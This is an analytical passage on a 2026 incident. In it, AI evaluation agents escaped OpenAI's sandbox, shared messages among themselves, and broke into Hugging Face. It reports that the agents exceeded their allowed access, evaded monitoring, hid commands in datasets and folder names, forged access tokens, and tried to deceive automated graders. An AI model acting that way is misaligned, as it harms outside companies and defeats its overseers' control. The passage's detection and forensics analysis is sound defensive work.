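An internal team had also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet around 26 May.

Correlation worked well on 27 June. The responders started from one alert and connected it to the evaluation, the message exchange and the route through Artifactory. The mistake was letting the run continue. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the evening before, and they kept it for more than a week.

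The repair after the second alert closed the route that the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how significant the message exchange was. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July, and that afternoon they began leaving each other messages again, this time in folder names. Viewed separately, the findings of 27 June and 5 July looked like a noisy test and a software flaw. A case file that combined them would have described a group of cooperating agents that had taken over a server.

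These events also show a weakness of time to detection as a score, because the result depends on which start and end points are used. The time from the takeover on 26 June to the first correct alarm was little more than a day at most, which seems fast. The time from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to the alert of 19 July was eleven and a half days, and the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended almost six days before that alert.

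That last alert, at 12:03, came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not from the chain that led to Hugging Face. By 14:43 agents had read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and by 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

Responders took another day to find the link to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Few unrelated attacks would share all of these details, so the match, which combined evidence from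 both companies, had a very high likelihood ratio.

OpenAI claims its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents often discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident and gives no false alarm rate for it. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came before the breach but didn't prevent it.

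A new rule on pausing may therefore matter more than the new monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff who are paged about an agent to pause its activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have stopped the run.

### The signals at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security telemetry to separate real signals from daily noise, and that "the correlation of those signals" flagged the compromise. Earlier research aimed for this kind of correlation, and it apparently worked on a new kind of intruder. It remains unclear why the agents were still able to operate for the whole weekend.

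Secondary accounts of the 27 July timeline disagree about whether the software connected the signals during the attack. According to noze, several sensors raised signals, but nothing correlated them. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, reports that the software did join the signals into a coherent attack, but then failed to raise the alert's priority and page the on-call team. knightmare (2026), in *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？*, writes that the tools had linked some of the signals but that no alert reached the person on call.

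The two accounts call for different fixes. If correlation failed, Hugging Face needed better ways to link alerts, but if the priority was wrong, it needed better ranking and a way to page responders. The company's disclosure fits Hatagale's version better. It credits correlation with the discovery, and the improvement it lists is that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. But the disclosure doesn't say when the software joined the signals. If that happened only on Monday, both accounts could be partly right.

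According to all three accounts, the alert didn't get the priority it deserved. A correlator that ranks alerts by the value of the affected machine could easily rank this one too low, because a program that converts datasets looks unimportant. Ranking by what an intruder could reach from that machine would have put the alert near the top.

Paging someone on Saturday might well have been enough, without an automatic shutdown. Agents first ran commands on a worker at 16:07, and noze dates the credential that gave them administrator rights on several clusters to 22:43. If the signals were available soon after the first command, a person would have had more than six hours to disconnect the workers, compared with 75 seconds in the example of the fast attack.

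Some of the agents' failures could also have served as signals. Hatagale describes an early attempt to make a worker request credentials from the cloud provider. A filter rejected the address, and the agent switched to a dataset that made the worker read its own files. Switching methods after a rejection distinguishes an agent from ordinary software. Later, the cloud provider's permission system refused every real change the agents attempted. But many other failures happened on the agents' base machine or at other companies, where Hugging Face had no sensors.

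### What an attack graph could have contained

Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides the attack into seven steps and observes that all of them belong to long-established techniques. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly puts the novelty in the operator's speed and autonomy. That should favour attack graphs, but a familiar technique can still rely on an unknown flaw. The steps differ in whether a defender could have drawn them beforehand:

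| What the agents gained | What made it possible | Could a graph have contained it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access from the sandbox | An unreported flaw in Artifactory | Only by assuming an unknown flaw |
| A worker's secrets, then control of the worker | Unsafe processing of uploaded datasets | Only by assuming an unknown flaw |
| The identity of the machine under the worker | Workers could reach the service that issues machine credentials | Yes, from the network settings |
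| Full control of that machine | A storage program's account could start privileged programs anywhere in the cluster | Yes, from the permissions |
| Administrator rights on several clusters | One shared credential with far too many rights | Yes, from the permissions |
| Access to the internal network | A network key among the cluster's stored secrets | Yes, if a scan had found the key |

A graph of published flaws would have missed both entry points and every step that followed. The test for *k*-zero-day safety, which counts the unknown flaws an attacker needs, would have given a more useful warning. OpenAI's sandbox could reach Artifactory and Artifactory could reach the internet, so one unknown flaw was enough to escape and the score was 1. Rebuilding the server after 5 July removed the known flaw but left the score at 1, and the agents found another flaw within two days.

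Hugging Face's clusters also scored 1. After exploiting the dataset flaw, the agents could continue with permissions and stolen credentials, and needed no other software flaw. Identity-path mapping is designed for this situation. Hatagale reports that a single stored object exposed 136 keys, including the shared credential, which Hugging Face had mistakenly given administrator rights. That credential was a choke point, and giving each cluster its own limited credential would have closed many paths at once.

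A map would probably have listed other dangerous permissions too, and the right one looks obvious in hindsight. But a company can fix a shared administrator credential without knowing who will attack or how they will get in.

Even when such maps are kept current, they can miss conditions that an intruder has added to the network. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable parts of Artifactory's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. A graph that OpenAI had generated from the server's intended configuration would not have contained those leftover files.

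### How the agents weakened the links

Most correlators rely heavily on addresses. The Hugging Face attackers worked from many short-lived sandboxes and sent their commands through ordinary public websites. According to noze, they used more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service that records web requests, as well as text-sharing sites and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. Reputation filters don't block these services because millions of people use them legitimately.

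The use of Hugging Face's own datasets made detection especially difficult. A compromised worker fetched new commands from one dataset and uploaded its results there, while the agents read and wrote the same dataset from outside. The worker and the agents never connected to each other, so a network sensor had no connection between them to record. Reading datasets was also normal activity for such a worker.

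OpenAI reports that the control program checked for commands every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day from each worker. A rule that flags unusually regular requests to one dataset might have caught this, even though the destination was normal. Its false alarm rate would depend on how many legitimate programs check for updates in the same way.

Changing addresses did not affect the causal links between events inside Hugging Face. The malicious dataset had to reach a worker, and the worker had to read secrets before anybody could use them. HOLMES, which follows such links through a provenance graph, could in principle have connected these events. The first theft would have been harder to detect, because the worker's own process read the secrets and no new program started. An alert on outcomes, such as a data service starting a shell, would suit the later command execution better than the first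 theft.

Stolen credentials were less useful than usual for linking the steps of this attack, because the agents also stole a *signing key*, which let them issue new, valid access tokens themselves. A correlator that matches thefts with logins would find no earlier theft of these forged tokens. A service can instead compare the tokens it accepts with the company's record of issued tokens, and treat any that are missing from the record as forged.

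In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Early reports had described a single agent. The agents ran on two models. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

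With this many agents, the steps of one attack chain could belong to different runs. For example, one agent obtained a production credential from a worker on 11 July and posted it to the message board at 05:04, and an agent in another evaluation later used it. Hugging Face could record the theft and the use of the credential, but not the message that connected them. OpenAI's tool-call records could include the message, but OpenAI had no logs from inside Hugging Face's workers.

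The message board would also cause a dependency explosion in a provenance graph. Any agent that reads the board may have acted on any earlier message, so after 70,000 messages almost everything seems to depend on everything else. Recording which messages each agent opened would reduce the number of apparent dependencies.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the intrusion as an attempt to cheat, in which the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and tried to steal them. But METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Under either explanation, the agents were after files that few companies would rank as valuable. Hugging Face reports that the customer content they accessed consisted of five datasets, whose names suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, an earlier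 benchmark from the same research group.

The agents sent their destructive cloud commands in a test mode that changes nothing, according to Hatagale, and only 56 of the recovered actions carried data out. A model fitted to past intruders would probably have predicted theft of customer records or a ransom demand. A detector triggered only by encryption or large transfers would have missed most of the attack. The intermediate steps were easier to anticipate, because administrator rights and working credentials are useful for almost any goal.

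OpenAI had better data for a forecast in its own records. On 13 May, an agent that couldn't find a file searched Hugging Face for it using somebody else's exposed credential. On 26 May, agents found six more such credentials and set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that these events are connected with the July intrusion, but they follow the same pattern, in which an agent stuck on a task looks for the missing material at Hugging Face. A forecaster who studied these agents' past behaviour could have named Hugging Face as a target, but would have had little reason to do so from the behaviour of human intruders.

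The agents' tasks also helped determine which runs became dangerous. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47. Agents with more room to reason could also be more likely to take part. OpenAI could have used this to decide which runs to watch most closely, without predicting any attack steps. An outside victim wouldn't know what task an agent had been given, so only the company running the agent can make this kind of forecast.

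### Reading the logs afterwards

Hugging Face grouped the recovered actions into roughly 6,280 clusters. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 105 hours to read them all. The company instead used language models to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. It reports that this took hours, when it would normally take days.

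Hugging Face first tried models through their providers' commercial services, but they were little help. The investigation required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hatagale and noze identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

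Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before an incident. The case supports this advice fairly well, since the refusals came when time mattered most. The case does not show that GLM-5.2 is better at forensics than the models that refused, because those models never completed the same work.

Much of the evidence was also unreadable at first. The agents had split, compressed and encrypted the data they sent, so a plain search of the logs for passwords and keys missed most of them. But the agents had left the encryption key in their own logs. After GLM-5.2 worked out the method, Hugging Face recovered four times as many exposed secrets as the plain search had found. Replacing only the credentials found in the first search would have left three quarters of the known stolen ones valid.

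Replacing credentials more broadly protects against this kind of gap, and Hugging Face began doing so as a precaution. This is disruptive because every program that uses an old key needs a new one, but it doesn't depend on anyone decoding every log.

Evidence from outside the two companies helped reconstruct part of the attack. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-intelligence team found two public repositories that the agents used for storage. The team catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about four and a half days. The repositories were public while the agents were using them, so outsiders could collect evidence during the attack.

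Even with all these records, some findings remain limited. Network logs rule out a bulk copy of the internal database, according to noze. But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the lack of bulk extraction in the logs doesn't mean no data left. OpenAI's report, for example, mentions rows from private datasets and four private code repositories.

### Using the case to test a detector

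Defenders will want to test their rules on this attack, and Hatagale suggests recording which numbered action first triggers a rule's alarm. A rule that responds at action 5,000 gives the company more time than one that responds at action 11,000. This measure usefully complements time to detection because it also shows how much an agent tries before anybody notices.

But the result would apply to an unusual attack. The agents had reduced safeguards and a shared message board, and they were trying to get a better test score. OpenAI reports that some tried to deceive the automated graders, but reports little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A criminal could order agents to work slowly and hide from security staff, so they might trigger fewer alerts than these agents did. The criminal would also be less likely to leave complete logs on a machine that the victim could reach.

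The case also provides little evidence of how much agents' behaviour varies. Several agents used the same technique to get secrets out of a worker, but they could copy it from each other, so their actions were not independent samples. Estimating how often agents find the same route by themselves would require separate runs without a message board.

The public accounts are weakest on false alarms. They concentrate on alerts that turned out to matter, so a company can't tell from them how often the same combination of signals appears on a weekend with no attack. Anyone who tests a detector on the replay should therefore mix in ordinary logs from the same kind of system.
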